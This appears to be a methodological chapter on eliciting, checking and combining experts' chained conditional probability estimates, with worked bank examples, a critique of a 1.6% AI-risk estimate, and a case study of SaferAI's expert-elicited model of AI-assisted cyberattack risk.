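Some checks are more sensitive than others. Lowering P(S2 | S1) from 0.40 to 0.30 cuts the product by a quarter, but it lowers the average in the second check only from 0.20 to 0.18, because few banks have faulty agents. If only one bank in a hundred had one, the average would move by 0.001, too little to notice. The fourth check is even weaker, since any total up to 0.20 passes.

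### Returning the conflict to the expert

The facilitator should first show the expert both figures as counts, without suggesting which is wrong: "Your three answers imply about 22 banks in 1,000, and you also said 60. What were you picturing each time?" She might realise that she had forgotten to treat two failures as evidence about the bank, and raise her stage answers. Or she might find that her 60 included banks that lost records in a fire, and lower it. The analyst should keep the original answers alongside the revised ones.

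The best evidence for asking about reasons comes from language models. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had a GPT-5.1 forecaster answer 1,587 questions along with linked versions of each, such as its opposite. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent values improved the score by 2.8%. A second model, trained to reconcile the answers after reading the forecaster's reasoning, improved it by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. An untrained model removed every contradiction but made the score 4% worse. None of the links involved conditional questions, and people may respond differently than language models do.

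### Settling the conflict by rule

If the expert can't explain the gap or is no longer available, the analyst can adjust the answers by a fixed rule. The simplest rule uses logarithms, which turn the chain rule into a sum, and spreads the gap equally over all four answers. The direct total is 0.06 / 0.0225 = 2.67 times the product, and the fourth root of 2.67 is 1.278. The analyst multiplies each stage answer by 1.278 and divides the direct total by the same number.

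| Question | Expert's answer | After repair | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent | 0.20 | 0.256 | 0.20 |
| Weak checks, given a faulty agent | 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.40 |
| Bad backups, given both | 0.375 | 0.479 | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.06 | 0.047 | 0.044 |

The repaired answers multiply to 0.047. Their sum of squared errors on the logarithmic scale is always smaller than that of the originals, and here it falls from 0.33 to 0.09. But a single answer can get worse, as the first one did. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Averaging the two gives 0.45 for both, which makes the first answer worse if 0.40 was right.

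Equal weighting assumes that all four answers are equally likely to be wrong by a given factor and that their errors are unrelated. If so, the product of the three stage answers is much less reliable than the one direct answer, so the repaired total lies three quarters of the way from the product to the direct total on the logarithmic scale. With nine stages it would lie nine tenths of the way, and the stage answers would have little effect on it.

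An analyst who doesn't believe this can give each answer its own typical error, e, again on the logarithmic scale. Each answer then takes a share of the gap equal to its e² divided by the sum of all the e². If the direct total is typically off by twice as much as a stage answer, it takes 4/7 of the gap and the repaired total is 0.034. If the bank has good records on faulty agents, the analyst can fix the first answer at 0.20 and spread the gap over the other three, which gives 0.42, 0.52 and a total of 0.043. (A stage answer of 0.90 would rise above 1 under the equal rule, so the analyst has to cap it and move the others further.)

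The product deserves more weight when:

- data support some of the stage answers;
- the pathway makes a vivid story, which people tend to overrate as a whole;
- the total is so small that nobody has a feeling for it.

An expert's direct answer about the whole sequence deserves more weight when she has seen how often that sequence happens, as an insurer might have. It also deserves more weight when the chain has many likely stages or when her conditional answers barely differ from her marginal ones. Conditional questions are also harder to answer, as Bruza and colleagues found in their study using candies.

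### Whether coherent people are more accurate

Contradictions can also help an analyst decide how much each expert should count. In coherence weighting, she first finds the coherent set of answers nearest to what the expert said. If the expert's answers are p and the nearest coherent ones are y, the distance between them is

d = √[Σ(p − y)²]

One common formula gives an expert a weight of e^(−βd), where d measures how incoherent the expert's answers are and the analyst chooses β. A perfectly coherent expert has a weight of 1, and a larger β reduces the weight of incoherent experts more.

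Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, improved on a plain average by up to 30% by repairing people's answers and weighting them by coherence. Their data came from 58 psychology students, who judged sets of linked statements on 60 topics. For example, they gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Someone who answers 0.70, 0.20 and 0.60 is incoherent, because the first two should add up to the third. The nearest coherent answers are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.70, at a distance of 0.17. If the weighting parameter β is 10, this person gets about 18% of the weight of a coherent one.

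Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed these data in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* to separate the gain from weighting from the gain from repair. Weighting alone reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. In a second set of data, from 2,858 people who judged marginal and conditional probabilities about two species of turtle, it reduced the error by up to 38.0%. Both figures are the best among many combinations of formula, β and group size. People in the turtle task, unlike a panel estimating AI risk, had all the numbers they needed to calculate the answers with Bayes's rule, so answering correctly mostly required being coherent.

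The moon question is a closer comparison. Someone who knows it was Armstrong will answer 1, 0 and 1, which is coherent without any effort, but someone who is guessing will find it hard to stay coherent, especially if other questions come in between. Weighting worked better when the students saw linked statements separated by all the other topics than when they saw them together. The facilitator should therefore ask for the direct total well away from the chain, perhaps on another day, and keep calculators out of the room.

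Two findings by Collins and colleagues count against relying on the weights. Students' coherence on other topics only weakly predicted their accuracy on the topic in question, so a coherence test on unrelated questions is a poor way to pick experts. Also, four people in the turtle experiments answered 0.50 to every question, which is coherent, and with a large β the formula sometimes gave them enough weight to spoil a group's answer. In a chained estimate, asking directly for the total probability would expose such a person, because they would again answer 0.50, while three stages at 0.50 multiply to 0.125.

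Other results support repair more firmly than weighting. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that repair always made answers more accurate, while the gain from weighting varied with the method and was smaller on questions that were not used to set the weights. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* found a significant gain from weighting in nearly half a million estimates that roughly 16,000 people gave about the 2008 US presidential election.

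Fifty British intelligence analysts judged how likely a man was to belong to each of four tribes. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 1, but on average they added up to about 1.65. Repairing the probabilities reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, and a plain average of all 50 repaired sets reduced it to 0.09. Giving the more coherent analysts extra weight made this average slightly less accurate.

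Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, also found large gains from repairing and averaging answers. But neither of the two structured methods they tested, one of which split Bayes's rule into parts, made people more accurate or better at handling correlated evidence. Dividing up a problem apparently doesn't help people notice that its parts share a cause.

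### Consistency tests for language models

Researchers can ask a language model linked questions in separate sessions, so that it can't see its earlier answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, did this with ten checks, including the chain rule for two and for three stages. They measured a contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's answers, and counted it as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event 0.50 and its opposite 0.60. OpenAI's o1-mini, then a strong reasoning model, failed the two-stage check on 41% of one collection of questions and 66% of another.

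Models that broke the chain rule more badly also tended to have worse Brier scores. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 for two stages and from 0.69 to 0.78 for three. For the weighted average in the bank's second check, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, perhaps because that check is insensitive. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. When they repaired a model's forecasts by rule, the model became more consistent on the checks they had used, but not reliably more accurate.

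Newer models do much better on some of these tests. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on problems much like the bank's, in which the model has to infer a hidden cause, such as whether a news source is careful or careless. Each model gave the probability of a claim directly, and then gave the inputs to a formula for calculating it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated probabilities differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

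Within every model, larger gaps between the direct and calculated answers went with larger errors. This is partly arithmetic, since two different answers to one question can't both be right. Which answer was better depended on the model. When Gemini's two answers clearly conflicted, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error. This is a reason to learn how a forecaster tends to go wrong before deciding how much weight a repair should give each answer.

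Rewording questions, as Potash does, is also worth doing with human experts. If the gap between an expert's answers changes direction when the analyst rewords the question, it is probably noise, and averaging will reduce it. If the direction stays the same, the analyst should ask her about the gap.

Changing how questions are asked can remove contradictions from a model's answers without adding to what the model knows. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future share returns. The least coherent model was about 100 times as incoherent as the most coherent, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and by Brier score largely agreed. One model became almost perfectly coherent when it was given all 14 linked questions at once. When the questions were asked separately, adding an irrelevant remark or an uninformed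 guess to the prompt could make it about ten times as incoherent.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that models generally broke Bayes's rule when updating on evidence, but improved drastically when they could reason at length and run code. A model that calculates its answers will pass most consistency checks even if its inputs are poor.

### Coherent and wrong

Suppose another expert believes the bank's three failings are unrelated. She gives a probability of 0.20 for every stage whatever the condition, 0.04 for both defences failing, and 0.008 for the total. Her answers pass all five checks exactly, although the correct total is 5.5 times as high.

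Coherence weighting would favour her over the colleague who gave 0.0225 and 0.06. On the logarithmic scale, the colleague's four answers are 0.49 away from the nearest coherent set, so with β = 5 they get a weight of about 9%. The plain average of 0.008 and the colleague's repaired 0.047 is 0.027, but the weighted average is 0.011. The weighting would have moved the estimate away from 0.044 and towards the expert who missed the shared cause.

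No consistency check will expose her mistake, but her written notes on each condition may.

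## Combining experts and carrying their uncertainty to the total

After checking each expert's answers, an analyst usually has to combine them into one total. The order in which she averages and multiplies can make that total several times larger or smaller. Suppose expert A gives each of three stages a probability of 0.9, whatever happened in the earlier stages, and expert B gives each 0.1.

| Method | Total |
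|---|---|
| Average the answers for each stage, then multiply | 0.125 |
| Multiply each expert's answers, then average the totals | 0.365 |
| Take the geometric mean of the two totals | 0.027 |
| Average the log odds of the two totals | 0.049 |

The largest of these figures is more than 13 times the smallest, although all four use the same six answers.

### Why the order matters

Suppose the analyst believes that one of the two experts is right about the whole pathway, but can't tell which. She gives each an even chance, so she puts the first stage at 0.5. If that stage happens, she learns something about the experts, because A thought it nine times as likely as B did. The chance that A is the one who is right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second stage has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If that stage happens too, A's chance rises to 0.988, and the third stage has a probability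 of 0.89. The chain rule gives

0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.365

which is the average of the experts' totals, 0.729 and 0.001.

Averaging by stage keeps each expert's weight at one half throughout, as if the early stages were no evidence about who is right. The analyst then makes the same mistake as an expert who reuses her marginal figures. For any number of experts with starting weights w, the combined answer for the second stage should be

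P(S2 | S1) = Σ w × P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) / Σ w × P(S1)

where the probabilities on the right are each expert's own. The analyst doesn't have to calculate this, because averaging the totals has the same effect.

A and B both think the stages are independent, but the stages are dependent in the average of their probability distributions. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that averaging generally fails to preserve independence that the experts agree on. They doubt that this is always a fault, since the agreement may be coincidental rather than based on an understanding of causes.

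Averaging by stage is correct if whether an expert is right about one stage is unrelated to whether they are right about the next. If A is an AI engineer and B a specialist in backups, for example, the analyst can give A more weight on the agent and B more weight on the backups. Dietrich and List warn that using different weights for different events can produce incoherent probabilities. A chain avoids that problem because any set of conditional answers is coherent. If the analyst thinks it equally likely that the experts' errors are unrelated across stages and that one expert is right throughout, they can average the corresponding totals, 0.125 and 0.365, to get 0.245.

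A later paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017), makes a case for combining opinions on basic events first and working out compound events from the results. It notes that the probability of "rain and heat" also requires an estimate of how the two are correlated, which the analyst could take from the experts' own opinions. For A and B this would give 0.125, because each believes the correlation is zero. The dependence that raises the total to 0.365 comes from the analyst's doubt about which expert to believe.

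### Averaging probabilities or log odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. This avoids a defect in the geometric mean of probabilities, which combines A's and B's estimates into 0.027 for the harm and 0.520 for no harm, when the two should add up to 1. Averaging log odds gives 0.049 and 0.951.

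Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds give the most different results when experts disagree by orders of magnitude, as the reviewers of Carlsmith's report did. Soares put the risk at 77% and Thorstad at 0.00002%. The average of their probabilities is 38.5%, while the average of their log odds corresponds to 0.08%. If Thorstad had said 0.2% instead, the average probability would hardly have changed, but the log-odds figure would have risen to 7.6%. An analyst who averages log odds therefore has to trust experts to distinguish a very small probability from a far smaller one.

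The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging probabilities in the case described above, where one expert is right and nobody knows which. It also argues that averaging log odds gives inconsistent answers when there are more than two outcomes. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log odds gives each event 32.5%, so the total is 97.5% instead of 100%.

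Rescaling the figures makes them add up to 1, but the total then depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. For A and B, the total is 0.049 if she distinguishes only "all three stages happen" from "not all three", 0.061 if she also records where the chain first breaks, which gives four outcomes, and 0.125 if she uses all eight combinations of stages that do and don't happen. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.365 in every case.

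Dietrich and List nevertheless prefer the geometric approach when experts share the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, as they might after a good discussion. If all the experts learn a new fact, the geometric approach gives the same result whether the update comes before or after the analyst combines their opinions, provided she uses the same full list of outcomes both times. Plain averages lack this property, which is why A and B's second stage came out at 0.5 or 0.82 depending on the order.

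When experts hold separate private evidence, neither kind of average is right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, find independent evidence and move to 25%. Their combined evidence justifies 10%. If they had both started at 10% and moved up to 25%, it would justify 50%. Panel members who have read and discussed the same briefing have much less independent evidence, so combining their answers this way would count the same facts several times.

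There is also a statistical argument for log odds. Random errors pull an average of probabilities towards 0.5, just as they pull one person's estimates. According to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, the median does not have this problem, and the average of log odds arguably doesn't either.

On questions with known outcomes, averaging experts' log odds has mostly been slightly more accurate than averaging their probabilities. Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared methods using 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions about world politics, and averaging log odds gave better Brier scores. Moving the averaged forecast further towards 0 or 1 improved the scores again. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, averaging log odds scored 0.130 and averaging probabilities scored 0.138, where lower is better. Moving the log-odds average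 closer to 0 or 1 did not help there. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the two scores to 0.116 and 0.122, so weighting mattered more than the averaging method.

These tests scored forecasts of single events, not totals calculated from chains of conditional probabilities. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.01 gets a penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.001 gets a penalty of 0.000001, although the first forecast implies ten times the expected loss of the second.

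The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds can change a decision about money or lives. Suppose two experts put the bank's total at 0.001 and 0.10, and the bank has no idea which of them is right. With 100 million euros at stake, its expected loss is the average of 100,000 euros and 10 million, or 5.05 million. Averaging log odds gives a total of 0.0104 and an expected loss of 1.04 million, so the bank would turn down a safeguard that costs 2 million and removes the risk. If either expert may be right, that would be a mistake. However, the plain average is vulnerable to careless answers, since a single answer of 0.50 on a panel of ten adds about 0.05 to the total.

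Performance weights are a third option. In the Classical Model, described in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), experts also answer questions whose true values the analyst can look up, and their scores on these determine their weights. Hanea and Nane report that equal weights often give equally good central estimates, but that performance weights describe uncertainty better. They also cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. An analyst who wants weights for a pathway should therefore include conditional questions among the scored ones.

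When a pathway's total feeds into an expected loss, the best default is the plain average of the experts' totals. Averaging log odds makes more sense for a well-informed panel whose members have shared their evidence and have reasons for their very low answers. The analyst should choose the rule before she sees the answers, so that she can't pick the one that gives the total she prefers.

### From ranges to a range for the total

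The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, and the analyst can carry these through to the total by simulation.

1. Fit a probability distribution to each answer. For the third bank question, one expert's best guess was 0.55 and her 80% range ran from 0.25 to 0.70. If her best guess is a median, the analyst can put 10% of the probability below 0.25, 40% between 0.25 and 0.55, 40% between 0.55 and 0.70, and 10% above that.
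2. Choose one expert at random, with a probability equal to her weight.
3. Draw one value from each of that expert's distributions.
4. Multiply the values to get one possible total.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The average of the results is the combined total, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark out a 90% range.

Choosing one expert for each run means that the same expert's answers are used at every stage. If the analyst chose a new expert for every stage, the average total probability for experts A and B would drop from 0.365 to 0.125.

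Distributions can also take a smoother shape, such as a bell curve or a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Hanea and Nane point out that a standard curve adds information beyond the percentiles, and this added information may not match what the expert thinks. The analyst can show her the fitted curve and ask whether it looks right.

### Why best guesses can't simply be multiplied

A best guess could be a mode (the most likely value), a median (the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below) or a mean, and these differ when the distribution is lopsided. Suppose an expert's uncertainty about each of the bank's three stages follows a beta distribution that peaks at 0.125 and has an 80% range from 0.06 to 0.37. Suppose also that the stages are independent, and that her errors on them are too.

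| Best guess | Each stage | Product of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.125 | 0.0020 |
| Median | 0.18 | 0.0058 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.0080 |

The average of the simulated totals is 0.0080, which matches the product of the means. Multiplying the modes gives a quarter of that. Multiplying the medians doesn't give the median of the simulated totals, which is about 0.0047. For likely stages, multiplying the modes overestimates the total instead. If each distribution peaks at 0.875 but has a mean of 0.80, the product of the modes is 0.67 and the product of the means is 0.51.

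An analyst who needs a single figure for each stage should therefore use the mean of the fitted distribution. In the third bank question above, if the expert's probability is spread evenly within each interval, the mean is 0.51, while her best guess is 0.55.

### Errors that run the same way

Multiplying the stage means gives the correct mean total only if the expert's errors at different stages are unrelated. An expert who is generally optimistic or pessimistic will tend to err in the same direction at every stage. If each run draws one value from the beta distribution above and uses it for all three stages, the average total rises from 0.008 to 0.018. Runs with high values produce products far above the average, and runs with low values can't offset them because no product falls below zero.

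Shared errors widen the range as well. Suppose an expert's answer for each of n stages has a typical error of e on the natural logarithm scale, and the errors on any two stages have a correlation of r. The typical error of the product, on the same scale, is

e × √(n + n × (n − 1) × r)

For six stages with an error of 0.3, which is a factor of about 1.35, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Log error of the total | As a factor |
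|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 6.0 |

An estimated total of 0.01 would typically have a range of about 0.005 to 0.02 if the errors across stages are independent, but about 0.002 to 0.06 if they are fully shared. Many simulation programs draw each stage independently by default, so their ranges are too narrow when an expert is consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

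Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. They estimate the failure rates of a plant's identical valves from the same data, so an estimate that is too low for one valve is too low for all of them. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (PRAs are probabilistic risk assessments) tells analysts to account for this correlation, because the average risk otherwise comes out too low. The effect on total risk has been very small in many plant studies. The correlation is more concerning for an AI pathway, because one person's general outlook can affect their estimates for every stage.

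An analyst can find out roughly how strong the correlation is by asking each expert, "If you learned that your answer for the agent was too high, would you lower your answer for the backups?" She can also run the simulation twice, drawing the stages independently the first time and using the same percentile for every stage the second time. If both versions lead to the same decision, she doesn't need to determine the correlation more precisely.

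### The 1.6% estimate

In 2022, Bates, a health economist, entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in a contest for essays that might change the Future Fund's estimates of AI risk. The fund, a philanthropic organisation, had estimated that if advanced AI is invented, the probability of catastrophe is about 15%. Bates argued for about 1.6%, using the kind of simulation described above but drawing each stage's probability from a different person's estimates.

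In one survey, 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises, all on the assumption that someone invents the AI. Averaging their log odds for each stage and multiplying the resulting probabilities gave an overall probability of 18.7%. When asked directly for the probability of an out-of-control AI causing a catastrophe, they gave an average of 23.2%.

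Bates then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. He simulated 5,000 totals, each time picking one answer at random to each of the six questions, possibly from different people, and multiplying the six answers. About half of the totals fell below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of the totals' odds corresponded to a probability of 1.6%.

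He says the figures are low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a stage at 100% leaves that total unchanged. This is true, but it doesn't by itself lower the average. The following table separates the effects of the sampling and the averaging, and includes figures that Bates gave in the discussion of his essay.

| What he combined | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
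|---|---|---|
| Stage averages, then multiplied | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Simulated totals that mix people's answers | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own total | 17.3% | 2.3% |

With plain averages, the simulation gave the same result as multiplying the stage averages, as it must when the stages are drawn independently. The fall to 1.6% comes from averaging the log odds of the totals. Averaging the log odds at each stage before multiplying gave a total nearly 12 times as high.

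Mixing different people's answers also lowered the estimate. Keeping each person's answers together raises the average probability from 9.7% to 17.3%, because people who gave high answers to some questions tended to give high answers to others. Bates acknowledged that his method is very sensitive to such correlations, but argued that the ones in his survey were too weak to overturn his conclusion and that an error of this size matters little when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the shape of his distribution, since the totals still have a low geometric mean when each person's answers are kept together, but a weaker defence of 9.7% as an average.

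A few very low answers also had a large influence. At a reader's request, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, which raised the result from 1.6% to about 7%.

The most damaging objection comes from Bates's own simulation, in which 7.6% of the totals were above 35%. If the totals describe possible worlds, as he says, those above 35% alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall risk, which is already more than 1.6%. The contest asked for probabilities that could serve as fair betting odds, and for a bet with fixed stakes the right figure is the average of the probabilities.

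The comparison with aliens fails at the same point. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but seeing none would be no surprise, so the average is misleading when the question is whether there are any at all. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 33% or 3%, the average of 18% is the probability of catastrophe, because each risk is already the probability of a yes-or-no event.

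Bates replied that any single figure matters less than the distribution, and that funders should find out whether the world is dangerous or safe. He compared this to owning a house that a bad electrician may have wired. If the risk of fire is either 1% or 50% a year, the owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding what to do. This is good advice when there is a fact to discover, but a spread of survey answers doesn't show that there is one. Someone who thinks the outcome depends on a fair coin toss in 2040 and someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99% will both answer 50%, but only the second would learn much from research before 2040.

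His claim that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore goes further than his survey data, which show that many combinations of people's opinions multiply to a low figure. The 17.3% average of the respondents' own totals better summarizes what they believed about the probability of catastrophe, although it too depends on who answered and on whether the six stages cover every route to catastrophe.

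### What to report

A combined total can hide disagreement between experts. If the analyst reports only 0.365 for A and B, a reader may think both are moderately worried, when one thinks the harm likely and the other thinks it almost impossible. The report should list each expert's total and stage answers next to the combined figure, using code names if the experts want to stay anonymous. For a panel of four of the bank's experts, the list might look like this.

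| Expert | Faulty agent | Weak checks | Bad backups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.044 |
| Pessimistic | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.086 |
| Optimistic | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.023 |
| Assumes independence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.008 |

The average of the totals is 0.040. Averaging by stage and then multiplying gives 0.034, and averaging the log odds of the totals gives 0.029. The choice of method matters much less here than it did for A and B, because these experts' answers are closer together. Because the answers are listed, a reader who thinks the last expert overlooked the shared cause can leave her out, which raises the average of the totals to 0.051.

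## Case study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with human and language-model panels

Cybercrime is a good subject for a full-scale chained estimate because it leaves more records than most of the harms people fear from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. It is the fullest published attempt at an estimate of this kind so far. SaferAI published the study in December 2025 alongside its general methodology.

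### Fifty estimates per expert

Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a type of victim and a method. They range from amateurs who trick office workers by email to state agencies that steal secrets. For each scenario, the expected yearly damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

The probability of success itself depends on a chain of steps, and an attempt succeeds only if every step in the scenario does. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network or spreading through it.

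The researchers first used incident data and expert review to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had full use of an AI of a given ability, which they measured with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers picked five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard. For each task, they asked what value every factor would have if that task were the hardest one the AI could solve.

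Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for the study took part. They estimated a single scenario, in which criminals attack small firms with ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. Each expert had to estimate the scenario's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of the four numbers of the IDEA protocol, so each round required 200 numbers from each expert. Between the two rounds, superforecasters led a discussion in an online workshop.

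To estimate total damage, the researchers fitted a distribution to each answer and simulated one expert at a time. This avoids the errors of multiplying best guesses and mixing different people's answers in one chain. The human panel's average simulated total was higher than at least three quarters of the individual simulated totals, so a minority of very high results largely determines the expected damage.

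Fifty estimates may have been too many. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of one factor. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another. A narrow range therefore can't be interpreted the same way for every expert, though the correlations don't show who was right.

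### Two groups with the same evidence

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had tried the method on a single step nine months earlier, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They asked how likely a criminal group was to create working malware, given that it had completed the earlier steps and had an AI that could solve a certain Cybench task. Without AI, the probability was 25%. They invited 20 experts, and seven answered all the questions. They later set aside the answers of two who had misread the question.

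The session lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each of five tasks. The experts worked in two groups, which received the same material. Both groups put the probability at a little under 30% for the easiest task, but their estimates diverged as the tasks got harder. For the fourth task, the three people in group A first answered 55%, 40% and 60%, then 60%, 55% and 60% after discussion. The two in group B went from 35% and 32% to 33% each. Discussion narrowed the spread within each group but widened the gap between their averages from 18 percentage points to 25. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports an average gap of 16.6 points across all five tasks.

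The groups disagreed about how much an AI that solves hard contest puzzles would help criminals. Group A thought it would help a great deal, because many criminals lack technical skill. Group B thought that real malware work involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles don't test, and that few criminals know how to use such an AI well. Murray and colleagues recommend experiments in which some people attempt realistic work with AI and others attempt it without. Unlike more puzzles, these experiments might settle the disagreement.

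If the other steps are equal, using group A's average for the fourth task instead of group B's raises the total by about three quarters. If SaferAI had run only group A, that group's final answers of 55% to 60% would have looked like a consensus. Five people are too few to show how often groups diverge like this, but splitting a panel in two takes little extra effort and can reveal the divergence. The ransomware study brought its experts together in one workshop, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

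Participants also asked how well defended the victim was, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. SaferAI's later methodology addresses the last question by requiring success more than nine times out of ten. The tasks were also presented in order of difficulty, and some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time, a problem that is harder to fix with clearer definitions.

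### Conditioning on the previous step

In the ransomware study, the experts estimated each step on the assumption that the step before it had succeeded. In symbols, the question was

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ is success at step i and B is the AI's benchmark level. Murray and colleagues start from the full chain rule, then argue that conditioning on the previous step alone gives the same total, because every step is necessary and an attack with a failed step can't succeed.

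This doesn't follow. If every step is necessary, a successful attack includes all of them, but that doesn't determine how informative the earlier steps are about the next one. The shortcut is exact if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, or if the expert learns nothing more about the next step from the earlier ones once she knows about the latest. All three of the bank's failings are necessary for a loss, yet the shortcut gives 0.032 instead of 0.044. With six stages and the same two types of bank, it gives 0.002 instead of 0.009.

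Some attack steps do have the required property. An intruder who has spread through a network must have got into it, so anyone who assumes the spread also assumes the entry. But Murray and colleagues say the steps need not happen in the order listed, and that an attacker may use the same tactic several times. Other steps, such as staying unnoticed, run alongside the rest, so success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at everything above it on the list.

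How much this matters in practice depends on what the experts imagined. An expert estimating the fifth step of an attack may well imagine an attacker who has completed the first four, regardless of the form's wording, and her answer would then be the right one. We can't tell from the published numbers whether the experts did this. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes the estimates as conditional on the success of "previous steps", in the plural. Analysts should copy that wording, and they can list the earlier steps in each question by adding one sentence.

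The difference can get lost when others reuse the numbers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) take their step probabilities for one type of attacker from SaferAI's ransomware scenario. They define each as conditional on all the earlier steps, which makes the product exact by definition. But SaferAI defined the figures with the shorter condition, and relabelling them doesn't change what was estimated. Anterola and colleagues also apply the figures to a different attack, the takeover of a whole network, where different steps are hardest. They treat the product, about 0.084, as a placeholder and report that plausible changes to two steps move it between 0.05 and 0.12.

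### What the model leaves out

SaferAI sets the leak term to zero for simplicity. This makes the estimated level of risk too low, but it can make the estimated increase from AI either too high or too low. Suppose AI raises the probability of success by the listed route from 0.01 to 0.03, while unlisted routes add about 0.01 with or without AI. The risk doubles, from 0.02 to 0.04, but the model's estimate triples. If AI mainly helps with unlisted routes, the model leaves out most of the increase. SaferAI's broad steps reduce the problem, because an expert who estimates the chance of "getting in" can count any way of getting in.

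To save work, the researchers did not ask how AI would change steps that already had a probability of at least 85%. This was reasonable because the probability of such a step can rise only to 1, which would increase the total by at most 18%. Three such steps together could increase it by up to 63%, which is still less than the disagreement between the pilot's two groups on a single step.

A more serious omission is the link between the success rate and the number of attackers. If AI makes attacks succeed more often, they become more profitable and more groups will try them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this link but do not model it. Suppose an expert thinks it equally likely that AI helps criminals a lot, giving 30 active groups and a success rate of 0.06, or hardly at all, giving 10 groups and a rate of 0.02. If each group makes 100 attempts, multiplying the averages gives 20 × 100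 × 0.04 = 80 successful attacks. But the two cases give 180 and 20 successful attacks, so the correct average is 100. It is higher because the larger number of groups occurs together with the higher success rate. Simulating one expert at a time doesn't fix this, since the program still draws each factor independently.

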